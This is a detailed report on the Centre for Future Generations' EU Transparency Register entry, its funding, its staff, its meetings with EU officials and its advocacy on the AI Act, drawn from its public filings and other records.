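# The International Center for Future Generations' EU lobbying registration on frontier AI

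## Who is registered, and what the EU register requires

The International Center for Future Generations (ICFG) is a think tank in Brussels that works on advanced AI, biotechnology, neurotechnology and climate interventions such as reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. Since late 2024 it has called itself the Centre for Future Generations (CFG). Part of its work concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, though it mostly uses the term "advanced AI" in its own documents.

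ICFG is listed in the EU Transparency Register (number 286697151251-49), a public database of organisations that try to influence EU law and policy. According to the register, its purpose is to show the public which interests are represented at EU level, on whose behalf, and with what resources. Kergueno (2025), in *New data, more corporate access*, put the number of registered organisations at nearly 13,000.

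### History and change of name

Steven Schuurman and Laurens de Groot launched ICFG in March 2021. The Centre for Future Generations' *Our mission* page describes Schuurman as a tech entrepreneur and de Groot as a social entrepreneur. ICFG began operating in March 2022, when it hired its first staff and opened an office in Rotterdam. It opened its Brussels headquarters in September 2023. These dates come from the International Center for Future Generations' *Our Governance Plan 2021-2025* (2023), which also lists a fifth programme, quantum technologies, that ICFG has since dropped.

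ICFG announced its new name in the Centre for Future Generations' *Introducing CFG, a brand built for a changing world*. The announcement bears no date, but it describes the new College of Commissioners as just confirmed. The European Parliament approved that Commission on 27 November 2024, so the change most likely falls in the last days of November or in December. (The same announcement dates the start of the organisation to "late 2023", which fits the Brussels opening and not the founding.)

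The legal paperwork seems to have followed within weeks. Companyweb's *Information about CFG*, a page on a commercial company-data site, lists a filing published on 3 January 2025 about the Belgian body's designation and articles of association. This filing probably records the formal change of name in Belgium. Records of ICFG's lobbying from before December 2024 are therefore likely to use the old name, and those from the few months afterwards a mixture of the two.

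ICFG spells the foundation's new statutory name with "Center" in some documents and "Centre" in others, so the register number is a safer search term than the name.

### Two legal bodies, one entry

ICFG consists of a foundation in the Netherlands and an association in Belgium. The Dutch foundation receives donations and has tax status as a public-benefit organisation (ANBI). The Belgian association employs staff and works in Brussels with funding from the foundation, as ICFG explains in the Centre for Future Generations' *Policy Plan 2026-2028* (2025).

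| | Dutch foundation | Belgian association |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal form | Stichting | Non-profit association (vzw in Dutch, ASBL in French) |
| National number | Chamber of Commerce 82190720 | Enterprise number 0801.920.576 |
| Seat | 's-Hertogenbosch; Rotterdam in 2023 | Brussels |
| Board, November 2025 | Steven Schuurman, Cressida Pollock, Ian Goldin | The Dutch foundation, represented by Schuurman, and Laurens de Groot |

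The foundation thus sits on the board of the association it funds. Companyweb lists the association's founding date as 22 May 2023, four months before the Brussels headquarters opened.

It is harder to establish whether the registrant is the Dutch foundation or the Belgian association, because ICFG prints the register number next to both. The Centre for Future Generations' *Financial information* page lists the number directly under the foundation's statutory name and above its Dutch Chamber of Commerce number. A profile on the Centre's website also gives the foundation as the statutory name, with the register number shortly below. But the last page of the Centre's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the number after the Belgian association's address and company number.

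The foundation is the likelier registrant, because the first two pages name no other statutory body. They are somewhat better evidence than the annual report, where the number is listed last, after the details of both bodies, and may belong to the organisation as a whole. There is also an obvious case for the association, since it employs the people who work in Brussels. The register entry would settle the point, because its first heading gives the registrant's name and legal form.

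ICFG should have only one entry, whichever body registered. Under the EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines*, organisations with branches in several countries register once and include the other branches' activities and resources in the same entry. They should explain which bodies the entry covers under heading 12 (membership and affiliation). For ICFG, this matters most for the financial figures, because the association's own accounts differ from those of the foundation that finances it.

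A few errors in ICFG's publications can mislead someone matching records. The *Financial information page* gives the foundation's fiscal number as 86237027, but the policy plan gives it with nine digits, as 862370279. The same page calls the Belgian body an "international non-profit association (ASBL)", but Belgian law has a separate form for international associations, the AISBL, and the policy plan describes an ordinary ASBL. The annual report, dated July 2026, lists the association's address as Avenue des Arts 44, although ICFG moved to Norrsken House in Rue du Commerce in January 2026.

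Arq, a new foundation, is now a third organisation to distinguish. Centre for Future Generations' *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home* announced that ICFG's advanced AI portfolio would move to Arq, under Max Reddel. The announcement is undated, but ICFG's news list, on the page for Centre for Future Generations' *CFG announces Climate Horizons Fellowship*, places it after the October 2025 conference. Arq is to be financially and operationally independent, so the single-entry rule gives no reason to expect ICFG's entry to cover Arq's lobbying. ICFG says it will continue to work on AI itself.

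### What counts as influencing policy

According to the EU Transparency Register, the Commission, the Parliament and the Council of the EU set the present rules in a joint agreement that took effect on 1 July 2021. The rules apply to "interest representatives", the register's term for any person or organisation whose activities are meant to influence EU decisions. Legal form and size make no difference, so the term covers charities and think tanks as well as companies.

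The register covers a wide range of activities, including meetings and conferences with EU institutions, replies to consultations, communication campaigns, and writing or commissioning position papers, amendments, open letters and research. An activity is covered if it is meant to influence the making or implementation of EU policy or law, or the way EU bodies make decisions. ICFG could not easily argue that its work falls outside this definition, because it says in its policy plan that it proposes solutions and advocates for their adoption, and that it shapes international governance "by influencing EU policy".

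Some contact with officials does not count as a covered activity. Experts can answer a direct and specific request from an EU institution for facts, data or expertise without it counting. This exemption is relevant to think tanks such as ICFG, which says it gives regular private briefings to senior policymakers. A briefing that ICFG sought in order to promote a policy would count, while one that an official requested for information might not. Unplanned encounters are also exempt, as is following EU policy purely for academic or journalistic purposes.

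### Which contacts depend on registration

Registration is formally voluntary, but each institution can make certain contacts conditional on it. Commissioners and members of their private offices (cabinets) may meet interest representatives only if they are registered. At the Parliament, an organisation must register before it can obtain long-term accreditation, take part in intergroups (informal groupings of members around a theme) or speak at a public committee hearing. The Commission also requires interest representatives to register before it can appoint them to certain seats in its expert groups.

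The Commission recommends, but does not require, that respondents to its consultations give their register number. If they give it and agree to publication, the consultation's title appears automatically in their register entry. A consultation's absence from an entry is therefore weak evidence that the organisation did not reply.

A group that wants access to Commissioners' cabinets has little choice but to register. ICFG states in its annual report that it met the cabinet of Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis in 2025 about the planned Biotech Act. If the Commission followed its rule of meeting only registered groups, ICFG was registered by then.

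### Accuracy, conduct and complaints

Registrants write their own entries and are responsible for their accuracy. A joint Secretariat screens new applications, monitors data quality and can ask for clarification, but publication in the register does not imply approval by the institutions. The declared figures are best read as ICFG's own statements, which the Secretariat may have queried.

Every registrant must review and confirm its whole entry once a year. If a registrant misses the deadline, the register marks the entry as suspended, then deletes it if the registrant does not act within two weeks. Registrants should enter other changes within three months. An active entry has therefore been fully confirmed within about the past year, although the financial year it describes may have ended well before that confirmation.

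Registrants also commit to a code of conduct with 16 rules and principles on how they deal with the EU institutions, and they must inform their staff of it. Any person or organisation may complain to the Secretariat that a registrant has broken the code, and the Secretariat may investigate if the complaint is admissible. A registrant found to have broken the code can be removed from the register. In more serious cases, it can also be banned from registering again for between 20 working days and two years, and the measure can be published on the register's website. The registrant has 20 working days to ask the register's Management Board for a review, and can then turn to the Court of Justice or the European Ombudsman.

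Removal would cost an organisation its meetings with Commissioners, which gives the code some force. There is no fine among these sanctions.

### Why there may be no lobbying cost

A think tank's register entry will usually not show what it spends on lobbying. Organisations that declare themselves non-commercial have not had to provide a lobbying budget since 20 September 2021, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* page.

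The exemption works through the registration form. Under heading 8 the applicant chooses whose interests it represents, and the choice determines the financial questions under heading 14:

- An organisation that promotes its own commercial interests, or those of its members, estimates the yearly cost of its EU lobbying and picks a range.
- A consultancy or law firm acting for clients names them and declares the revenue from lobbying for each.
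- An organisation that represents no commercial interests declares its total budget and main sources of funding, and names each contributor who gave more than €10,000 and more than 10% of the budget.

The rules replace the lobbying estimate with a figure for the whole organisation, including research and rent. They do not treat the lobbying as free or too small to report. Foundations and think tanks normally fall in the non-commercial group, though classification depends on what an organisation does, not its legal status. ICFG, as a public-benefit foundation with a non-profit association, fits the description.

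Transparency International EU objects to the arrangement and wants the same reporting duties for everyone. *Lobbyists*, on its data site Integrity Watch EU, calls side-by-side comparisons between the categories "factually misleading" because they compare a non-commercial group's total budget with a company's lobbying budget. The objection to such comparisons seems right, since a think tank with a €5 million budget may spend less on lobbying than a company that declares €1 million.

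For example, LobbyFacts shows "None declared" for the lobbying costs of The Future Society, another non-profit that works on AI policy, in the 23 September 2024 version of its entry. The same entry lists seven high-level Commission meetings and four people doing the work of two full-time lobbyists, so "None declared" cannot mean that the lobbying cost nothing.

### What ICFG's entry contains

As of 5 December 2026, the declared contents of ICFG's register entry had not been found, and there is no dated version to cite. The table covers the same points using material ICFG has published elsewhere, none of which is a register declaration.

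| Item in the entry | Declared value | Nearest information outside the register |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First registration | Not found | Probably before the 2025 meeting with the Dombrovskis cabinet |
| Last update | Not found | None; the rules require one every 12 months |
| Category | Not found | ICFG calls itself a "think-and-do tank" |
| Goals | Not found | To help policymakers "anticipate and govern rapid technological change" |
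| Fields of interest | Not found | AI, biotechnology, neurotechnology, climate interventions |
| EU files targeted | Not found | In 2025: the Biotech Act, the Preparedness Union Strategy, the Medical Countermeasures Strategy and enforcement of digital laws, including the AI Act |

ICFG describes its goals in more than one way, so these descriptions should be compared carefully with the register entry once it is at hand. The ANBI form from the Centre for Future Generations (2024) gives the foundation's legal purpose as keeping the earth viable for future generations of people and animals. This includes combating climate change and biodiversity loss, and managing the risks of advanced technologies, such as AI, biological and nuclear technologies. The mission in the policy plan covers only technology governance.

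The list of EU files matters most for AI. Registrants must name particular laws and initiatives, if possible by their full official titles, so "artificial intelligence" alone would not be enough. Two entries to look for are the AI Act and the code of practice. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, sets duties according to the risk an AI system poses. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different products. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary and helps providers of these models comply with the Act.

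ICFG's current entry may no longer list files it worked on in 2023 or 2024, since registrants name their most recent targets. Earlier declarations remain available on the EU's open data portal, data.europa.eu, and LobbyFacts keeps register data going back to 2012. These archived versions are better sources than the live page for the years when the Act and the code were being developed.

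## Checking the declared funding

ICFG's register entry, including its declared budget and donors, was not found. But ICFG publishes enough about its funding elsewhere to work out roughly what the entry should contain.

### What ICFG has to declare

Under the EU Transparency Register's guidelines, a non-commercial registrant such as ICFG gives its total budget for the most recent closed financial year as an exact amount in euros. It also selects its main funding categories from EU funding, national public financing, grants, donations, members' contributions and "other", which covers sources such as reserves.

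A registrant has to name a donor and give the amount only if the donor's total contributions in a year exceed both €10,000 and 10% of the registrant's budget. In the guidelines' example, an organisation with a budget of €100,000 has to declare a contribution of €15,000, but one with a budget of €1 million does not. ICFG is large enough that only the 10% threshold matters, so a donor could give it several hundred thousand euros a year without appearing in the entry.

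The guidelines define "budget" loosely, as annual income and expenditure. This definition is hard to apply to ICFG, which spent far more than it received in both 2024 and 2025.

### Three years of figures

The Dutch foundation publishes a yearly ANBI form, the standard disclosure for Dutch public-benefit organisations, with its balance sheet, income and spending. The figures below for 2023 to 2025 come from these forms and are not register declarations. The Centre for Future Generations' *Standard form publication requirement Fundraising institutions (ANBI)* gives the 2025 figures, and the previous year's Dutch version, *Standaardformulier publicatieplicht Fondswervende instellingen*, gives those for 2023 and 2024.

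| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | €2,660,000 | €3,730,060 | €5,416,507 |
| Total spending | €1,962,502 | €4,796,626 | €7,121,698 |
| of which lobbying and advocacy | €417,386 | €610,720 | €939,563 |
| of which gifts | €841,558 | €3,250,405 | €4,769,341 |
| of which management and administration | €626,080 | €916,079 | €1,409,345 |
| Result for the year | €697,498 | −€1,066,566 | −€1,705,191 |
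| Reserve on 31 December | €3,882,513 | €2,815,947 | €464,976 |
| Lobbying and advocacy as a share of spending | 21% | 13% | 13% |

The form has a printed row for "Lobbying and advocacy" ("Lobby en belangenbehartiging" in Dutch). ICFG itself typed the label "Gifts" into the row for other expenses. The small remainder of each year's spending, €3,449 in 2025, is for "recruitment expenses", which in the Dutch original means fundraising costs.

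If ICFG's entry describes 2025, the declared budget should be near €5.4 million based on income or €7.1 million based on spending. If it still describes 2024, the figures should be about €3.7 million and €4.8 million, respectively. The threshold for naming donors also depends on which basis ICFG used. For 2025, it would be about €542,000 based on income or €712,000 based on spending.

### The donors

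Two philanthropic foundations, Dreamery and Tanka, provided ICFG's seed funding. In the Centre for Future Generations' *Funding principles*, ICFG describes Dreamery's support as part of co-founder Steven Schuurman's philanthropic giving and says the seed funding covers baseline costs for its first five years. A third foundation, Powoki, gives general operating support.

The International Center for Future Generations (ICFG) has published an amount for only one of the three donors, Dreamery. In its 2023 governance plan, ICFG put the foundation's contribution at €2,000,000 a year for the first five years. If Dreamery paid on that schedule, it supplied about 75% of ICFG's income in 2023, 54% in 2024 and 37% in 2025. Those shares are well above the 10% threshold, so an entry for any of those years should name Dreamery. No amounts were found for Tanka or Powoki, but if Dreamery paid as planned,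 all the other donors together gave €660,000 in 2023.

ICFG does not specify when the five years began. They ended in March 2026 if counted from its launch in March 2021, or will end in March 2027 if counted from March 2022, when it started work.

ICFG also thanks a group of programme funders, but shows them on its funding page only as logos. The supporters' page of the Centre for Future Generations' annual report includes the name "Long Term People + Planet Foundation". Two others are identifiable from their own publications, and both pay for work on climate interventions:

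- The Giving Green Fund, run by a group that researches climate charities for donors, announced a planned grant in Giving Green's *Centre for Future Generations* (2025). The money is for the climate programme's general operations, including more staff and a conference in Brussels in 2026. Giving Green does not state the amount. It had announced an earlier grant for the same field under ICFG's old name, in Giving Green's *International Center for Future Generations*.
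- The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, pays for a project on how governments might handle attempts to cool the planet.

No donor has been found specifically for ICFG's AI work. General support from Dreamery, Tanka and Powoki probably paid for much of that work, and one of the funders shown only as a logo may also have contributed.

ICFG discloses that Dreamery has a history of backing "pro-climate and pro-European political parties" in the Netherlands, Germany and at European level, and has supported youth-led campaign groups. ICFG refuses money from political parties and from groups that exist to further party interests. Dreamery's donations to ICFG do not break that rule, since Dreamery is a foundation rather than a party, and ICFG does not describe party politics as Dreamery's purpose. But the rule still allows funding from donors with party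 preferences, and readers of ICFG's work on EU law may want to know that its largest known donor has them.

Under heading 12 of the register, registrants should disclose relationships that are likely to involve coordinated lobbying, for example through sponsorship or a common controlling person. Schuurman chairs the foundation's board, and ICFG attributes Dreamery's support to his philanthropy. The need to disclose this connection depends on whether Dreamery also tries to influence EU policy in coordination with ICFG, and no evidence of this has been found.

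### Why the lobbying line is not a lobbying cost

The "lobbying and advocacy" line more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, and its share of spending fell only because gifts grew faster. Neither figure measures the cost of ICFG's EU lobbying on AI.

The line covers all of ICFG's subjects and is not limited to the EU institutions. In its policy plan, the Centre for Future Generations reports giving high-level briefings on reflecting sunlight to officials from seven countries, including the UK, in 2025. The form has no separate row for such work.

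ICFG also appears to have calculated the lobbying line by assigning 40% of a pool of running costs to lobbying and 60% to management, rather than by measuring what it spent on lobbying. In each of the three years, the line equals 40% of the combined total for lobbying and management, to the nearest euro. In 2025 that total was €2,348,908, and 40% of it is €939,563. If ICFG did split its costs this way, the line would rise in a year when it hired more accountants, even if nobody did any more lobbying.

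Some of the 40% is probably research. ICFG left the form's research row empty in all three years, although it describes research as one of its main activities. In a note to the 2024 form, the Centre for Future Generations says that it was founded mainly for "research and advocacy" and that most of its personnel costs relate directly to those priorities, but it doesn't separate research costs from advocacy costs.

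The line may also leave out a lot of lobbying. If ICFG records the foundation's donations to the Belgian association as "gifts", the salaries of people who meet EU officials are in the gifts row instead.

Two other sets of figures fit this reading. Companyweb lists a gross margin of €1,404,136.50 for the association in 2024, from accounts filed on 25 July 2025. Gross margin in Belgian accounts is roughly operating income minus purchases of goods and outside services, so the association must have had at least that much income. The foundation's gifts that year, €3.25 million, could have covered more than twice that amount. For 2025, ICFG's annual report lists €3.9 million of spending on salaries, contractors and staff hired through outside employers, but the foundation's form includes only €1,973,780 of personnel costs. The association probably spent much of the difference.

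However, gifts to the association probably do not make up the whole row, because the foundation also lists grants to outside initiatives among its uses of money. It does not say how much went to each.

A company in the register instead takes the share of staff time spent on lobbying and counts that share of its salaries, rent and office costs. It then adds campaigns, travel, consultants and a share of its membership fees. ICFG does not publish the figures needed for this calculation. Its annual report divides spending into direct project costs, which include staff time on advocacy, and core costs, which include public affairs. Each is just under half of the total, and both include some lobbying.

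LobbyFacts and Transparency International EU both want every registrant to follow the same rules and report a yearly figure for lobbying costs. ICFG's case supports that demand, because even three years of its fairly detailed accounts are not enough for a usable estimate of those costs. No figure was found for the cost of its EU lobbying on AI.

### Two mismatches in the 2025 figures

ICFG reported 2025 spending of €7,282,136 in its annual report, €160,438 more than on its ANBI form. Income is also higher in the annual report, at €5.58 million against €5.42 million, so the deficit is nearly the same in both documents, at about €1.70 million.

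The annual report's figures may differ from the form's because the report combines the two legal bodies, while the form covers only the foundation. ICFG does not state which bodies the report covers. If this explanation is right, the association received and spent about €160,000 from sources other than the foundation. The annual report would then be the better document to compare with the register, because a single register entry should include the resources of both bodies.

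The other mismatch is larger. The foundation's reserve fell by €2,350,971 during 2025, from €2,815,947 to €464,976, but its stated loss for the year was €1,705,191. A loss normally reduces the reserve by the same amount, as in 2024, when both figures were €1,066,566. In 2025 a further €645,780 left the reserve without appearing in the stated loss.

Several ordinary explanations do not work. The 2024 figures are identical in both forms, so ICFG did not restate the previous year. The balance sheet rows for earmarked funds are empty, so it did not move the money there. Repaying debts does not explain it either. The foundation's short-term debts fell from €2.35 million to €1.03 million in 2025, but paying a debt reduces cash and debt equally and leaves the reserve unchanged.

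Annual accounts would normally include a note on such a movement. ICFG left the form's field for a link to its accounts blank, and its written explanation only repeats the income and the loss. The "Annual Financial Report" link in the annual report leads to the same ANBI form. ICFG says in its policy plan that it publishes its most recent financial statements on its website, but no full accounts for the foundation were found, and the €645,780 remains unexplained.

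In its 2024 form, ICFG called a buffer desirable while it was still recruiting and said its board expected to reduce the buffer significantly over time. The annual report describes the 2025 deficit as a planned use of the reserve.

### From no government grants to no "primary" funding

In its 2023 governance plan, ICFG said it would "not accept corporate donations or apply for government grants", to protect its independence. The policy plan its board approved on 4 November 2025 is less strict. ICFG now refuses only "primary funding" from governments and corporations, and seeks grants from research agencies and public institutions as well as foundations.

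ICFG does not define "primary". On an ordinary reading, the new rule allows a ministry or a technology company to pay for a minority of ICFG's work, which the old rule did not. The change on corporate funding matters more for an organisation that lobbies on AI, because an AI developer could now become a secondary donor. There is no sign that one has, and the ANBI forms appear to show no income from companies in any of the three years.

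ICFG had already taken on a government grant when its board approved the new wording. ARIA offered the Dutch foundation up to £1,255,090 in a letter of 30 May 2025, published as *SAFEGEOGOV* (2025), after ICFG applied for funding. The project was to run from 1 June 2025 to 1 November 2026. The 2023 plan seems to have still been in force when ICFG applied, because the ANBI form for 2024 links to it as the foundation's policy plan and the November 2025 document states that it replaces the 2023 plan. ICFG may have relaxed the rule earlier in a decision it did not publish.

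Most of the grant is for other organisations. The budget in ARIA's *Funded projects* assigns about £420,000 to ICFG, £460,000 to the University of Leeds, £220,000 to the OECD and £150,000 to the Australian National University. But ICFG receives the whole sum and is responsible for distributing it.

A profile on ICFG's website describes it as "entirely philanthropically funded", which is hard to reconcile with the grant, at least once ARIA had started paying. The profile mentions an award from October 2025, so ICFG published or updated it after the ARIA project began. The profile's narrower claim, that ICFG takes no primary funding from governments, is consistent with the grant. ICFG is open about the grant elsewhere, and names ARIA as the project's funder in *Introducing SAFEGEOGOV*.

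The ANBI form does not show when ARIA's payments arrived. ICFG appears to have entered all its 2025 income as grants from other not-for-profit organisations and none as government grants. ARIA pays only for costs the recipient has already incurred, so its payments may have arrived after 2025. ICFG may also have counted ARIA as a not-for-profit organisation.

ARIA's terms prohibit ICFG from using the grant for lobbying, whether by its own staff or by an outside firm. The grant would still count toward the total budget ICFG declares in the register, so that total would include money ICFG could not legally spend on lobbying, the activity the register exists to disclose.

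Whether ICFG would have to name ARIA is a close call. Seven of the 17 months fell in 2025, so if ARIA paid in equal monthly instalments, it paid about £517,000 (roughly €600,000) that year. That is more than 10% of ICFG's income for the year but less than 10% of its spending.

### ICFG's case for its independence

ICFG argues that it is independent because neither companies nor governments are its main funders and political parties do not fund it. It also describes itself as "cause-neutral and solution agnostic", meaning that it does not commit in advance to a particular policy. Its case has some merit, because a think tank that depends on AI companies has a reason to go easy on them, and nothing in ICFG's accounts suggests that it depends on them. General support from a foundation also lets its staff choose their own subjects, which project grants often do not.

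The weaker point is ICFG's dependence on one private donor, which a rule against government and corporate money does not prevent. Dreamery probably supplied most of ICFG's income in 2023 and 2024, and the co-founder whose philanthropy it represents chairs the board.

In its November 2025 policy plan, ICFG says it would "ultimately" like no single donor or foundation to supply a majority of its annual income, and expects that this may take time. Dreamery's €2 million would have been only 37% of ICFG's income in 2025, when a majority would have required about €2.7 million. Either ICFG was thinking of earlier years, or one donor gave considerably more than €2 million in 2025.

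A shortage of money may force ICFG to make the change sooner than its plan suggests. At the end of 2025, the foundation's reserve would have covered less than a month of spending at that year's rate, and the seed funding was due to end within about 15 months. ICFG says it aims to stay at its present size in 2026 and widen its funding base. To stay that size without another deficit, it would need about €1.7 million more in income than it received in 2025, plus a replacement for any seed money that runs out.

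## Checking the declared staff and the recorded meetings

A non-commercial registrant does not declare its lobbying costs, so the number of people it declares is the closest measure in its entry of how much it lobbies. ICFG's declared figures for people, working time and Parliament access passes were not found.

### How registrants count their lobbyists

Registrants state under heading 10 of the form how many people carry out activities covered by the register and what share of their working time this takes. The EU Transparency Register's guidelines exclude staff who do no such work. Anyone who does it counts, paid or not, including interns, volunteers, consultants and academics. There is no minimum, so even one person who spends a tenth of their time on lobbying should be counted.

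The form has five percentage blocks for working time, which the system converts into full-time equivalents (FTE). Two people working half-time count as one FTE. In the guidelines' example, three employees spend 40, 20 and 10 hours a week on covered activities, for a total of 70 hours, or 1.75 FTE if a full-time week is 40 hours.

The Future Society's entry shows how one AI policy group filled in the form. In the version of 23 September 2024, which LobbyFacts preserves, the group declared one person at 75% of working time, two at 50% and one at 25%, which adds up to 2 FTE. The four were its executive director, its head of European AI governance and two other staff members. The group counted their time on research and interviews as well as on advising policymakers.

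Registrants must also include everyone who holds a Parliament access pass. The Future Society had no passes, although it had met Commission cabinets several times. A zero in that field is therefore weak evidence of how much access a registrant has to the Commission.

All these figures are good-faith estimates. Under the guidelines, registrants should update them during the year if staff numbers change significantly, for example from 12 people to 15. ICFG's staff probably changed by that much when its AI team left for Arq. If ICFG has updated its entry since, the current headcount may leave out the people who did most of its lobbying on AI, and an archived version would be the better source.

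### Why ICFG's figure could be far below 35

The Centre for Future Generations' annual report gives its size in 2025 as 35 "annualised full-time equivalent staff". This figure measures something different from the register declaration. It covers all four technology programmes, and presumably also the leadership, finance, personnel and communications staff who support them. Few of the support staff would count as lobbyists, and researchers would count only for the time they spend on influencing the EU.

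If 12 of the 35 spent a quarter of their time on EU lobbying, ICFG would correctly declare 12 people and 3 FTE. Some of its other work is aimed outside the EU. In 2025, for example, its staff spoke at an AI event in Washington and took part in a climate forum in South Africa.

A very low number would be harder to accept, because research meant to influence EU policy counts toward the declared staff and ICFG describes itself as a "back office to policymakers". If ICFG declared less than one FTE, it would have to be reading the definition much more narrowly than The Future Society did.

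### Which meetings officials publish

The Commission has the more complete records. Commissioners, members of their cabinets and directors-general (the heads of Commission departments) have long published their meetings with interest representatives, and LobbyFacts has lists going back to November 2014. In December 2024 the Commission extended this duty to all its managers, which Kergueno estimated would add about 1,100 officials. The rules now cover more than 1,400, according to *Who really has the EU's ear* (Kergueno, 2026). These officials may meet only registered organisations, and they must publish both their meetings and the minutes.

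The timing leaves a large gap for work on AI. The AI Act was already law by December 2024, so if ICFG discussed the draft with a head of unit, nobody had to publish the meeting. The code of practice came out in July 2025, and the wider rule covers only about the last seven months of work on it.

A register entry automatically shows meetings with Commissioners, cabinets and directors-general, which the Commission publishes within 14 days. The guidelines do not list other managers among these officials, so Integrity Watch EU, which includes managers' meetings, is a safer source for those.

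Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) and their assistants must also publish their scheduled meetings with interest representatives. Before the rule changed, only committee chairs and members with a leading role on a particular law had to do this (Porche, 2025, *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in*). The rule's current scope dates from November 2023, near the end of the AI Act negotiations, according to an unofficial copy of a European Parliament page.

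MEPs can still meet unregistered groups, so a meeting with an MEP does not show that ICFG was registered at the time. Some MEPs also seem not to declare their meetings as required. In June 2025, Porche counted 88 who had not declared any meetings since taking office, and thought it more likely that they had failed to declare meetings than that they had held none.

### What leaves no record

The rules do not cover purely social meetings or unplanned encounters. They also do not cover ICFG's briefings to national governments, because the Commission and the Parliament publish only their own meetings.

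Events are less clear-cut because an official who attends one does not necessarily log it as a meeting, though ICFG should describe events meant to influence EU policy under heading 9 of its entry. The Centre for Future Generations held an invitation-only lunch on a shared European AI research institute, whose guests included senior public-sector AI policy staff, but it does not name them on the event's page. The programme of ICFG's *Flagship Event*, held on 11 December 2024, lists the MEP Eva Maydell as a featured speaker on AI, competitiveness and values. Some MEPs enter events in their meeting lists, so Maydell's list is worth checking for that date.

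### How to search for ICFG

The register number (286697151251-49) is the best place to start, but the European Parliament warns on its meetings search page that a search by number may not find every meeting, because some members type in a name as free text or leave out the correct number. Porche found that members logged about half of their meetings this way.

The next step is to search by name. Dataharvest's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025) recommends trying both the full name and the acronym on LobbyFacts, and ICFG has had several of each:

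| Search term | Where it is most likely to appear |
| --- | --- |
| International Center for Future Generations; ICFG | Meetings up to late 2024, and some in the following months |
| Center for Future Generations | Meetings since late 2024; the foundation's ANBI form for 2024 has this spelling |
| Centre for Future Generations; CFG | Meetings since late 2024 |
| Arq | AI meetings since the team left ICFG |

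The official names may begin with "Stichting", and an official could easily write "International Centre" by mistake. A free-text search for "Future Generations" should catch every version except the acronyms, but it should also return some unrelated bodies.

It is better not to filter by subject at first. Porche found that "exchange of views" was among the most common subjects members gave, and a meeting recorded as "foresight" could have been about AI.

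A search of Commission records for 2025 should find ICFG's meeting with the cabinet of Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis, because cabinets had to publish their meetings throughout that year. If it does not, the problem is probably the search terms or the database.

### The meetings found

We found no official record of an AI meeting between ICFG and an EU official that gives the date, the official's name and the subject. The contacts below come from ICFG's own publications.

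| Subject | Contact | Date | Officials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | Direct contact about a "CERN for AI", a shared European research institute | 2025; no day given | Not named |
| AI | Invitation-only lunch on the same idea | Not found | Not named |
| AI | Talk at ICFG's flagship event | 11 December 2024 | Eva Maydell, MEP |
| Biotechnology | Meeting on the planned Biotech Act | 2025; no day given | Cabinet of Valdis Dombrovskis; no member named |
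| Climate interventions | Briefings and workshops on reflecting sunlight | 2025; workshops in September | Officials from EU institutions and several member states; not named |

The Dombrovskis meeting is the most specific contact with the Commission that ICFG reports, but it had nothing to do with the AI Act, so it should not count as lobbying on frontier AI.

Further meetings might appear in the records of three MEPs with leading roles on AI. Michael McNamara led the Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, a proposal to simplify how the AI Act is applied. Axel Voss and Brando Benifei were its shadow rapporteurs, the members who handle a file for their political groups. An unofficial website has copied all three MEPs' declared meetings from the Parliament's database, on the pages *Axel VOSS* (2026), *Brando BENIFEI* (2026) and *Michael MCNAMARA* (2026). Neither ICFG nor Arq is named in any of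 the 535 meetings listed there between July 2024 and May 2026.

This absence is somewhat informative, because Benifei and McNamara declared meetings with comparable non-profits that work on AI safety. Benifei met SaferAI in September 2025 and met The Future Society about the AI omnibus on 13 January 2026. McNamara met Pour Demain Europe about the code of practice in March 2025.

There are still several ways to miss a meeting. Three rows, two for McNamara and one for Benifei, link to a register entry but don't name the organisation. All three should be checked on the members' official pages, which the website links to and which are the version to cite in any case. Voss's list also stops on 24 November 2025, even though the website updated its data in June 2026. It seems unlikely that he had no scheduled meetings in those months, since he took on the AI omnibus in February.

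Voss's office knew ICFG's work. In the annual report, ICFG quotes his adviser Kai Zenner as saying that "no one else is using foresight for digital policymaking". The quotation is undated, and Zenner may have met ICFG before July 2024 or at an event, or may only have read its reports, so it does not show that Voss's office failed to declare a meeting.

The names in McNamara's list are also unreliable. "Open ai", "Digital Europe" and "Safer-AI" are marked "not in register", although all three appear elsewhere in these lists as registered, under slightly different names. Only 49% of McNamara's meetings have a match in the register, against 73% for Voss and 70% for Benifei. The label "not in register" beside a version of ICFG's name would therefore be poor evidence that ICFG was unregistered.

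### How many meetings would be a lot?

The Future Society is a reasonable comparison for ICFG's earlier years because it declared a total budget of €1.99 million for 2023, close to what ICFG's Dutch foundation spent that year. But The Future Society works only on AI, while ICFG divided its money among several technologies.

The Future Society's September 2024 entry lists seven high-level Commission meetings, but there were probably only six. Two have the same date, subject and cabinet member, and LobbyFacts warns that some meetings appear twice when the Commission edits its data. Five of the meetings were about the AI Act, all between October 2023 and June 2024, and four of those were with Werner Stengg. So a group with the equivalent of two full-time lobbyists could get regular access to the cabinets on this law, mostly through one contact.

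That total includes only the most senior officials, so it is not comparable with counts made under the wider rules. For those, Kergueno gives 27,523 Commission meetings between December 2024 and late April 2026, of which just 500 organisations account for 47%. That is about 26 meetings each. The remaining 16,800 or so registrants averaged fewer than one. (Integrity Watch EU, the source of the data, counts a joint meeting once for every organisation present, so the number of separate meetings is probably lower.)

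Even two or three published meetings would put a registrant outside the top 500 above that average. ICFG would need only a few to have had more access to the Commission than most organisations in the register.

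## Checking what ICFG asked for on AI rules

ICFG took a public position on the AI Act in late 2023, and the final law matches it in substance. General web searches turned up no ICFG submission on the code of practice or on the 2026 changes to the Act. Most of its documented advocacy on AI is for a "CERN for AI", a publicly funded research institute named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. We found no evidence that ICFG changed an EU decision on AI.

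| Date | EU decisions | ICFG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | AI Act talks near their end | Opens its Brussels office |
| Late November or early December 2023 | Talks stall over foundation models | Publishes its position on the Act |
| 8 December 2023 | Negotiators agree the Act | |
| July 2024 | Consultation on the code opens and draws about 430 submissions | No submission found |
| 4 September 2024 | | First CERN for AI report |
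| November 2024 | First draft of the code | |
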